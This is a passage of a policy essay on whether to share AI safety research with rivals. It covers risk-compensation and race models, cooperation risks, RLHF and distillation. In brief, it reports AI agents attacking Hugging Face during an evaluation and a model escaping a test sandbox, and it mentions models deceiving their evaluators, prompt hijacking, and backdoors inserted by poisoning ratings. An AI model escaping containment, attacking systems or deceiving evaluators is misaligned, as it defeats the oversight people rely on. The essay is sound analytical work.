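Sharing therefore reduces the expected loss by 3, provided that it doesn't help the rival build the system. Any such help reduces the benefit. With sharing, the average loss if the rival succeeds is 52, so the expected loss returns to 29 when the rival's chance of success reaches 29 ÷ 52, or about 55.8%. Sharing increases the expected loss if it raises that chance by more than about 5.8 percentage points.

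This margin shrinks quickly as the loss from a controlled system rises:

| Loss if the rival keeps control | Expected loss without sharing | Expected loss with sharing | Largest rise in the rival's chance before sharing stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.5 | 14 | 16.1 points |
| 40 | 29 | 26 | 5.8 points |
| 70 | 39.5 | 38 | 2.0 points |
| 90 | 46.5 | 46 | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | none |

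If a rival's controlled AI is as bad as its uncontrolled AI, sharing safety research achieves nothing, even if it gives the rival no other help. If controlled AI is worse, sharing does harm. Controlled AI could reasonably seem worse to someone who expects a runaway system to fail quickly and a dictatorship with obedient AI to last for centuries.

The margin also depends on how likely the rival was to succeed anyway. If that chance starts at 20% instead of 50%, with the original losses of 100 and 40, sharing stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance by about 2.3 percentage points. In both cases, the limit is about 11.5% of the starting chance.

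### What the two sides disagree about

People who oppose sharing may simply expect a greater loss from a rival's controlled AI. Remler's evidence of influence campaigns and surveillance supports a higher estimate of that loss, while Bauschard's doubts about military domination support a lower one. Estimates of the loss from uncontrolled AI vary even more, from an expensive botnet to human extinction. Someone who expects extinction would probably put the loss from controlled AI far below 100, unless they thought permanent dictatorship was almost as bad.

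They may also doubt that sharing would do much to prevent loss of control. If sharing reduced the rival's chance of losing control from 30% to only 28%, the margin in the original example would fall from 5.8 points to 1.1. Hubinger, who works on alignment, says "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, so companies have no such solution to share. Existing methods might still make today's models easier to control, but the benefit would be smaller if the rival didn't use them, had already developed something similar, or took more risks because it felt better protected.

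The third disagreement is about how much sharing would speed the rival up. Anthropic, discussing America's lead in computing power, urges democracies not to "make it easier for the CCP to catch up". A method for shutting down a model probably wouldn't help a rival catch up much, but a training method that makes a model better at following complicated instructions might, because customers and armies both want models that do what they ask.

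Nobody can estimate a rival's chance of success to within a few percentage points, so this calculation can't show whether sharing alignment research in general is wise. It is more useful for comparing methods. A tool that prevents accidents during testing without adding capability is worth sharing if the controlled loss is below 100. A method that noticeably improves the model is worth sharing only if it also greatly reduces the risk of losing control and the controlled loss is well below the uncontrolled one.

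### Would a rival leave an unreliable system unused?

The calculation assumes that an uncontrolled system does its full damage. Some opponents of sharing could object that a sensible government wouldn't put an unreliable system in charge of its weapons. If the rival noticed the problem and shelved the system, there might be no loss.

Remler offers some supporting evidence. He judges Chinese models good enough for selective use in intelligence analysis and military planning, but too immature for wider use. An army has to learn to trust a system, manage its failures and decide who is accountable for them. He expects these problems to slow adoption however well the models score on tests, but he thinks they are engineering and bureaucratic problems that China could eventually solve.

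The Chinese military, industrial firms and surveillance operators quickly adopted DeepSeek-R1 despite its weak protection against hijacking. In tests that Remler cites, almost 77% of attempts to hijack it with malicious instructions in its input succeeded, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1-preview. CAISI also found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models.

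The use of DeepSeek-R1 despite its security flaws is good evidence that such flaws won't keep a useful model out of service. It is weaker evidence that an army would knowingly deploy a weapon that might disobey orders, because a model that outsiders can hijack may still obey its own operator. DeepSeek-R1 usually does what its users ask, and an intelligence analyst can check its summaries before acting on them.

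The rival would also have to know that the system was unreliable. China's safety guidance warns of models that deceive their evaluators, which could pass tests and then misbehave in use. Commercial pressure might push developers to continue despite their doubts. Liu wrote that if he slowed down DeepSeek's training, other companies' models would still develop, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He was talking about losing his job to AI, not about an accident, but a developer worried about safety could face the same pressure.

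A government can refuse to deploy a dangerous model, but it has to build and test the model first, and the model may cause harm before it is shelved. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any customer could have used them to do so. Realtid reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at UK AISI.

The original figures show how reliable this restraint would need to be. If the rival shelved half of its uncontrolled systems before they did any harm, the average uncontrolled loss would fall from 100 to 50. Sharing would then reduce the expected loss only from 21.5 to 21, and would increase it if sharing raised the rival's chance of success by more than about 1.2 percentage points. If the rival shelved more than 60% in time, sharing would do more harm than good, because the average uncontrolled loss would fall below the 40 from a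 controlled system. The early adoption of DeepSeek and the attack during OpenAI's evaluation make restraint that consistent doubtful, but a military that was slow to trust AI with its weapons could still prevent some of the worst accidents.

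## Would better safety tools make a rival take more risks?

Better safety tools might lead a rival to start using an AI system it had kept out of service because the system was unreliable. If the rival already uses the system, it might release new versions sooner or give them more important work. Economists call this *risk compensation*. People take more risk because they are better protected, which offsets some or all of the benefit. In the earlier example of two developers, a shared method halved the riskier one's chance of an accident. If that developer responded by taking twice as much risk, its chance of an accident would be the same as before.

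### Car safety rules

Much of the evidence on risk compensation comes from cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government mandated safety features including seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman studied whether the rules had saved lives. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident about: "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

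Drivers want to arrive quickly as well as safely. If a crash is less likely to kill them, they have less reason to drive slowly. Faster driving also endangers pedestrians and cyclists, whom a padded instrument panel does not protect. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) explains Peltzman's conclusion that additional deaths outside cars had offset the lives saved inside them. Robertson points out that other researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths, and that Peltzman relied on trends in published fatality figures.

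Later studies of ordinary drivers mostly found that riskier driving offset only part of the benefit of safety devices. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the benefits of the devices appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found a larger offset, though its estimates were imprecise. Chirinko and Harper expected that requiring seat belts or similar restraints while relaxing speed limits would reduce deaths only modestly.

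*An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) reports that most of these tests found some offset but used aggregate data. Totals for a whole country can't show whether the people with safer cars were the ones who drove differently.

Racing drivers seem to compensate for safety improvements more than commuters do. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* covers Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, a complete offset. The essay *Notes on risk compensation* says the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series. Like racing drivers, AI developers gain a lot by finishing first, so the studies of commuters may understate how they would respond. But we can't infer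 the size of the effect in AI from either group.

### A developer choosing its speed

A simple model with invented numbers shows how better tools could even increase the chance of a disaster. Suppose a developer picks a speed *s* between 0 and 1, where a higher speed means building and releasing powerful models sooner, with less testing. The chance of disaster is *s*/*k*, where *k* is the quality of the developer's safety tools, so doubling *k* halves that chance at any speed.

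If there is no disaster, the developer receives 0.5 from its existing business plus *s* from going faster. If there is a disaster, it receives nothing. Its expected payoff is therefore:

expected payoff = (0.5 + *s*) × (1 − *s*/*k*)

Going slightly faster has a benefit and a cost. The benefit is a larger reward if the developer avoids disaster, which has a probability of 1 − *s*/*k*. The cost is a higher chance of losing everything, which amounts to (0.5 + *s*)/*k* for each unit of extra speed. The developer does best where the two are equal:

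1 − *s*/*k* = (0.5 + *s*)/*k*

Multiplying both sides by *k* gives *k* − *s* = 0.5 + *s*, so *s* = (*k* − 0.5)/2. If this gives a number above 1, the developer goes at full speed.

| Tool quality (*k*) | Speed the developer picks | Chance of disaster | Chance if speed had stayed at 0.25 | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.78 |
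| 2.5 | 1 | 40% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 6.3% | 1.13 |
| 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 1.31 |

When tool quality *k* doubles from 1 to 2, the danger at each speed halves, but the developer triples its speed, so the chance of disaster rises by half. Dividing the formula for speed by *k* gives a chance of 0.5 − 0.25/*k*, which rises until the developer reaches full speed at *k* = 2.5. After that, the chance is 1/*k*, which falls with each improvement. The tools have to become more than four times as good before a disaster is less likely than it was at the start.

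The developer gains at every step, even when the risk rises. Other people, who would suffer in a disaster but don't share the developer's profits, are worse off when *k* is 2 than when it is 1.

The 0.5 in the formula is the value to the developer of standing still. If it were 0, the chance of disaster would stay at 50% until the developer reached full speed, because the added speed would fully offset the benefit of better tools. If standing still were worse for the developer than a disaster, better tools would reduce the risk from the start. *Notes on risk compensation* derives the same three cases from a similar model of one laboratory. It describes the case in which better tools raise the risk as arguably the most plausible, because people at the laboratory presumably prefer life without AI to dying in an AI catastrophe.

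The essay compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes. Early safety improvements encouraged people to fly, and later ones greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. Flying more recklessly would save passengers little time or money, so airlines had no reason to offset the later improvements by taking more risks.

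The effect also depends on the kind of tool. In the model, better tools remove more danger at high speed than at low speed, which is why the developer speeds up so much in response. If a tool instead fixed a flaw that was equally dangerous at every speed, cutting the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, a developer starting from a *k* of 1 would raise its speed only from 0.25 to 0.275. The chance of disaster would fall from 25% to 22.5%, so the extra speed would cancel only half of the improvement.

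### Models with more than one racer

Competition gives a developer another reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

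A successful system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. In the model, the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

Risk rises with enmity and usually with the number of teams. It falls as µ rises, because capability then matters more and cutting corners matters less. The authors were surprised to find that information can also increase the danger. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

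| Conditions | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When both teams' capabilities are public, a team that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. When they are private, only teams with low capability take large risks. Public information is more dangerous than private information in the first row and less dangerous in the second.

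*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. Two states compete, and the one with the lower score still has some chance of winning. Decisiveness is how much a small lead improves a state's odds of winning. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, in which the state with the higher score always wins.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners on safety is more likely to change who wins. Public information about capabilities is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. When capabilities are public, some states learn that they are too far apart for competing to be worthwhile, while others learn that they are close and race harder.

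Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up its own missiles quickly. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing what it had.

They also consider races in which even the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each state then invests less in safety because it controls a smaller share of the total risk. This is the public-good problem again, and it suggests that a rival several months behind still matters.

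### Cheaper caution and safer speed

Neither of these two models includes the quality of safety tools, but it is easy to add. Suppose a new tool halves the performance that a team gives up by being careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is mathematically equivalent to doubling µ. With two teams, maximum enmity and private information, raising µ from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 33%. Better tools reduce the risk in this model, whereas they at first increase it in the model of a single developer.

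The two models have different results because they describe different tools. A developer has less to gain by skipping an automated test if it takes a day instead of a month, but has more reason to hurry if a tool would contain the damage from a hasty release. Some tools have both effects, so a government deciding what to share would need to judge which is larger.

If better safety tools make caution less expensive, a developer can use the money and computing power it saves to move faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that giving every firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether it also increases the risk depends on the size of the market.

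In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model the choice between deploying a dangerous technology now and waiting to understand it better. Two states learn about the technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race.

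In the paper's low-enmity example, one state leads and the other lags. Both states always use the most powerful AI if each deployment has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. A tool that cut that chance from just above 20% to just below 17% would therefore increase the overall risk, because both states would stop waiting. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest strategies available to them, so real rivals might be less careful.

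Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes another model by Trager and co-authors, in which companies trade safety against performance. Competition can erase the benefit of a safety breakthrough that everyone knows about, because companies use the breakthrough to build more powerful systems. Once performance becomes too expensive to increase, further safety improvements reduce the risk. This matches the case in the simple model where the developer is at full speed.

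### Where the models disagree

Large improvements in safety help in both models, but the models differ on small ones. Modeling Cooperation considers it "highly unlikely" that an improvement would raise total risk in practice. In its model, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. Stafford and colleagues take the possibility more seriously and warn that sharing incremental safety insights with rivals could backfire. Trager, Stafford and Dafoe worked on both models, so the disagreement comes more from the models' different assumptions than from rival schools of thought.

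Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results until they can make powerful weapons substantially safer. This advice is hard to apply to AI, where safety may improve through many small steps. In the simple model, doubling *k* raises the risk if the rival starts at 1 but lowers it if the rival starts at 2, and nobody has a reliable way to measure where a rival starts. Waiting also leaves the rival with worse tools in the meantime.

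In their model, enmity never makes the race safer, but it makes a given safety improvement more likely to help. Bitter rivals may already be using their most dangerous systems, so better tools are less likely to change their behaviour. Friendlier rivals are more likely to be holding back, and a small improvement could lead them to use those systems. If the model is right, hostility between Washington and Beijing is a weaker objection to sharing safety methods than it first appears.

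Another disagreement is about openness. Armstrong and colleagues find that learning about rivals can raise the danger, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that laboratories would slow down if they all published their capability findings at once. The findings differ because Armstrong's teams learn only how strong their rivals are and can still win by cutting corners, whereas Gan's laboratories all have the same methods, so none can get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

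### What would limit the extra risk

Making developers liable for their accidents would lower the risk, but it wouldn't necessarily stop them from taking more risks as their tools get safer. Formula One drivers risk their own lives, yet they still appear to have offset the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Stafford and colleagues distinguish this behavior, called risk compensation, from *moral hazard*, in which people are reckless because someone else bears the harm. Liability directly addresses moral hazard, but safer tools can lead a developer to move faster even if it bears every loss.

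We can compare three policies in the simple model. Under the first, a developer that causes a disaster also pays 1 for the harm to others, and its best speed becomes (*k* − 1.5)/2. The second limits the chance of disaster to 10%, and the third limits speed to 0.25.

| Tool quality (*k*) | No policy | Developer pays for harm to others | Risk limit of 10% | Speed limit of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
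| 1 | 25% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 6.3% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10% | 3.1% |

Even when the developer is liable for harm to others, the risk still rises at first as the tools improve. This rise is less worrying than it would be without liability, because the developer accelerates only when its gain exceeds the whole cost, including the harm to others. In practice, no company could pay for a worldwide catastrophe, so liability would be weakest for the worst accidents.

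Under the risk limit, the developer uses every improvement to go faster, but the chance of disaster never exceeds 10%. Under the speed limit, every improvement lowers that chance. Either limit would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would need a good estimate of the risk for the first and a measure of speed for the second.

Gan's more detailed model also supports limits on speed. With three competing laboratories, the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%. Making each laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, reduces this to 53.6%. A shared rule on how much computing power goes to capability research reduces it to 4.1%. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts, but they suggest that better safety work achieves much more when developers can't respond by racing.

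A government can't limit how fast a rival's developers work, but it could offer knowledge in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side loses by breaking it. When the rewards for winning are high, however, the pact prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

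Tools that reveal danger work differently from tools that reduce it. Suppose a developer believes its *k* is 2 and picks a speed of 0.75, but its true *k* is 1, so the chance of disaster is 75%. A test that exposes the mistake makes the developer slow down to 0.25, which cuts the chance to 25%. A test can have the opposite effect on a developer that is too pessimistic, because good news gives it a reason to speed up.

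If a developer knows that its *k* is equally likely to be 1 or 2, it picks a speed of about 0.42, and the average chance of disaster is 31.25%. A perfect test leaves that average unchanged, because the developer slows down after a bad result and speeds up after a good one. Sharing tests therefore helps most when rivals are overconfident. A tool that looks more protective than it is makes a rival overconfident, and could leave it in more danger than having no tool.

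### Evidence from AI developers

None of these studies measured how AI developers respond to better safety tools. The models show what could happen under their assumptions, and the driving studies cover people in a very different situation. There is no sound basis for estimating what percentage of the safety benefit AI developers would offset by taking more risks.

*Notes on risk compensation* suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have, because it makes models more reliable. The essay doesn't measure this effect, which would be hard to isolate because the same training also makes models more useful to customers. A company might have released them sooner for that reason alone.

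*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified AI race. Participants took more risks when they were behind. If real developers also respond mainly to their position in the race, better tools might change their behaviour less than the simple model predicts. But players in a game don't face the investors, regulators or military customers that influence a company's decisions.

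Chinese military and industrial users quickly adopted DeepSeek-R1 despite its weak protection against hijacking, which is also indirect evidence on this question. They may already be adopting AI almost as fast as they can, in which case better protection would mostly reduce the danger. But they could equally have kept the model out of their most sensitive work because of its known flaws, and better protection would then give them less reason to hold back.

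A company's release records could provide better evidence. Researchers would need to know which models it delayed, what risk it estimated for each one, and whether it shortened its delays after adopting a new safety tool. They would also need to compare it with a similar company that didn't adopt the tool, because competition could have shortened the delays anyway.

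## Can safety research help a rival build stronger AI or expose secrets?

A rival can benefit from safety research without taking extra risks. A method for making a model safer may also make it more capable, and a test for a dangerous ability may show people how to bring it out. Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of cooperating with a rival on safety research and judge how serious each is in different areas.

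### Four risks of cooperation

Sharing safety research could make the best models everywhere more powerful. Researchers call a performance gain that is a side effect of safety work a *capability externality*. A state that wanted to keep such a gain for itself would object to sharing the research. Bucknall and colleagues add that a state might have reason not to pursue a project even alone if it would advance dangerous capabilities.

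Cooperation could also help a rival catch up. The rival might apply the results to its own models, or learn from the people and equipment that the leader provides for the project.

A hypothetical example shows how these two risks differ. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If a joint project finds a method that saves both sides two months, the lead stays at six months, but both reach dangerous capabilities two months sooner. If the leader instead shares a method it already uses, and that saves the rival two months, the lead shrinks to four months but the best models get no better. A government that cares only about its lead would prefer the joint project, while someone who mainly fears that AI is advancing too quickly might prefer that the leader share its existing method.

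Cooperation could also reveal secrets about something other than AI. To estimate how much damage AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need detailed information about how that infrastructure works, which few governments would give a rival.

Finally, a partner could use the project to cause harm. It might hide a backdoor (a secret way to gain access) in software that both sides use, or misuse computers that the other side has lent for safety research.

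Bucknall and colleagues don't claim this list is complete. It leaves out the possibility that a rival with better protection takes more risks, and the harm a rival could do with AI that obeys it.

### How the risks vary between areas

Bucknall and colleagues examine the four risks in verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure is the hardware and software researchers use.

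| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

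These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. None is higher than moderate.

Verification gets low ratings for advancing capabilities because it mostly confirms what a developer has already claimed. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used probably won't make the resulting model better. Mathematical checks are an exception because they can uncover properties of a system that its developers didn't know about. Verification can also reveal secrets, since an inspector counting chips in a data centre may see how the owner protects the building. A country that helps design the checking system could also build in a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance later.

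Protocols get the lowest risk ratings because they usually put into writing what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since countries and companies have sometimes used international standard-setting to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues give examples involving China, but they describe such misuse by Chinese participants as the exception and say that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

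Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. Software that speeds up safety experiments may speed up other experiments too, although so much AI software already exists that one more package may add little. A shared computing centre would be more useful to a rival, which could run its own projects there, but the other partners would be more likely to notice than if the rival ran them at home.

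Evaluations can require knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, and joint testing may give a rival access to an unreleased model. Bucknall and colleagues therefore think rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols, but they say rivals shouldn't avoid working together on evaluations and infrastructure. They think some infrastructure, such as the British testing tool Inspect and its Singaporean counterpart Project Moonshot, reveals little about national systems.

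Bucknall and colleagues rated only the risks of each area and left the benefits for later research, so their ratings are an incomplete guide to what a government should share. Protocols are safe to discuss partly because they contain little that a rival doesn't already know, but this may also limit how much they improve the rival's safety.

### Learning from human feedback

The table doesn't include alignment training or interpretability, although both are central to the dispute about sharing. Alignment training changes how a model behaves, so any improvement in it directly improves the product. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

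After its first stage of training, a language model mainly continues text. If someone asks it how to boil an egg, it might respond with more cooking questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers, over many pairs. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

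People usually prefer answers that are correct and follow instructions, and they tend to reject answers that insult the user or explain how to build a bomb. Training a model on these choices, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes it both more useful and better behaved. Bucknall and colleagues use RLHF as their example of a capability externality.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) partly separates training for helpfulness from training for harmlessness. People rate the two qualities separately, and a separate model is trained to predict each rating. The language model is then trained to be as helpful as possible while keeping its expected harm below a set limit. A country could in principle share its ratings of harmful answers and keep its ratings of helpful ones, but the training procedure would still serve to make models both more helpful and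 less harmful.

How much a rival gains from a training method depends on what it already has. The basic recipe for RLHF is public, and *Safe RLHF* came from a team at Peking University, so explaining the recipe to Chinese developers would tell them almost nothing new. An unpublished improvement could matter much more. If an American company had found a way to make models follow long instructions reliably, a Chinese company that received it would have a better product without paying for the research. The product might also be safer, which is why such methods are hard to classify.

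Training materials can also reveal secrets. A company's instructions to the people who rate answers show what it wants its products to do, and a collection of forbidden answers about weapons may contain dangerous information. A partner could also commit sabotage by altering shared ratings so that a model trained on them misbehaves when given a particular phrase.

Alignment training seems riskier to share than anything in the table by the same four tests, at least when the method is new. It also offers more of what supporters of sharing want, because it can show a developer how to control its models, while a protocol can only require the developer to do so.

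### Looking inside a model

A developer could use interpretability research to check whether a model is hiding something from its testers. Understanding how a model works can also help people build a better one.

Interpretability research has already contributed to AI capability on a small scale. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described *induction heads*, parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of a word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used exercises based on this ability to find out why an alternative type of language model performed worse than the standard one. They then designed a new version that came close to the standard model's performance. One example can't show how often interpretability findings contribute to capability. The route is also less direct than with RLHF, because someone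 has to turn the finding into a design and then train a model to see if it works.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to joint interpretability research. Researchers generally need a model's weights to study its internals, and companies guard those weights closely. Rival laboratories could instead study an open-weight model, which both can download. They wouldn't necessarily lose much, since the best open models trail closed ones by only a few months.

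A partner could also supply an interpretability tool designed to miss certain kinds of deception. A recipient that relied on it might be worse off than with no tool. The recipient could train faults into a model and check whether the tool finds them, but might not think to include the kind the tool was designed to miss.

### Drawing out a model's best performance

Testers who want to know whether a model is dangerous need to see the best it can do, and the techniques they use for this are called elicitation. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". A model asked to multiply 17 by 24 might guess, but if it is told to work in steps, it can calculate 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408.

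This instruction considerably improved existing models' performance on many tasks, and developers have since built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. If testers explained how they got a model to perform unusually well at hacking, anyone with a similar model could try the same method.

A test can help a rival even if the testers keep their elicitation techniques secret. Someone trying to build a model with a dangerous ability can use the test's scores to check whether each change has helped. Developers also tend to train their models to do well on difficult public tests, which can speed up AI progress in general. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this habit could be useful if the tests measured safety.

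However, keeping elicitation techniques secret could harm everyone. If Chinese testers know fewer of them, they may underestimate their own models' capabilities and release a model they would otherwise have held back. Even UK AISI thought it had probably underestimated the Chinese models it tested.

One compromise is to share the testing software but keep the most sensitive techniques private. Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation on such software would probably avoid the problem. A Chinese laboratory could then run the same kinds of test as an American one, but it would have to find its own ways of drawing out a model's full abilities, so it might still underestimate what its models can do.

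### Obedience and political control

In RLHF, a model learns to give the kinds of answers that human raters reward. If they reward refusals to explain how to make nerve gas, it learns to refuse those requests. If their employer tells them to reward refusals to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, the same procedure teaches the model to avoid the subject.

Other safeguards can also be repurposed. A company can train a filter to recognise questions about biological weapons by showing it many examples, and a government could use different examples to train the filter to recognise criticism of its leaders. If interpretability researchers learned to find and suppress a model's knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, a censor might use their technique to suppress its knowledge of a protest.

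Chinese institutions already have methods for political control, as the leaked Baidu instructions and CAICT's scoring of models' answers show. Sharing a basic filter or an explanation of RLHF would therefore add little to what they can do.

Better protection against *jailbreaks* is a more difficult case. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets a model to break its rules. Bucknall and colleagues note that models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks despite advances in methods such as RLHF. Someone in China might use a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon or to read about a banned part of Chinese history. A defence that stopped every jailbreak would prevent both, so making defences more effective would also help the censors.

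American officials also have political concerns about models' answers. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House's science and technology office, complained that copying American models can remove safeguards meant to keep them "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Chinese officials could see such safeguards as political control too.

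A government that worries about helping censors could prefer methods that address one danger over methods that make models obedient in general. A secure environment for testing AI agents, for instance, helps keep a model from attacking outside computers but does very little to help a state control what its citizens read. But narrow methods may not solve the general problem of getting powerful models to do what people intend.

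### What rivals can learn without any sharing

How much sharing gives away also depends on what a rival can learn by other means. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

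According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said the companies had sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024. Moonshot AI allegedly used 18 American models to help train its Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 models, and DeepSeek allegedly used versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok to produce training data. The agencies said the companies avoided detection by spreading requests across many accounts and going through intermediaries. They also said Chinese leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but didn't direct it.

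In February, Anthropic had similarly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' accusations groundless. It defended distillation as a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In the longer version of its statement in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry accused the United States of double standards and said American companies' own research reports showed that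 they had extensively distilled Chinese models.

Both governments agree that distillation is widespread but disagree about whether the Chinese companies did anything wrong, and the law doesn't clearly settle this. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* reports that some legal specialists doubt that distilling a closed model amounts to theft, because a model's answers are unlikely to count as intellectual property the way a book does. Creating fake accounts and breaking a company's terms of service are separate complaints from theft.

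It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies gained. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Hindustan Times reports that some American researchers disagree, including Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI. They think distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent progress. Anthropic's figures count exchanges with Claude, so they can't show how much the Chinese models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures as a whole don't measure how much Chinese AI depends on distillation.

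If the accusations are even roughly accurate, a rival can learn a good deal about what a model does by using it. A developer can ask an American model to solve thousands of problems and train its own model on the solutions. It can also ask the American model to grade answers and use the grades in place of human ratings. Withholding alignment papers wouldn't prevent either practice.

A rival could copy much of a model's ability without its safeguards. If its developers keep the useful answers and throw away the refusals, their model can learn to write good code without learning which requests to turn down. Kratsios' complaint about lost safeguards is consistent with this. The risk strengthens the case for sharing safeguards, but developers who deliberately discarded the refusals might not want them.

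Some unpublished research is worth protecting because it contains information that rivals can't get through distillation. A model's answers don't reveal how its developer trained it, which experiments failed or how the company tests for deception, but a detailed paper could. The United States is also trying to make distillation harder. If it succeeds, Chinese companies will learn less from American models, and published or shared research will matter more to them.

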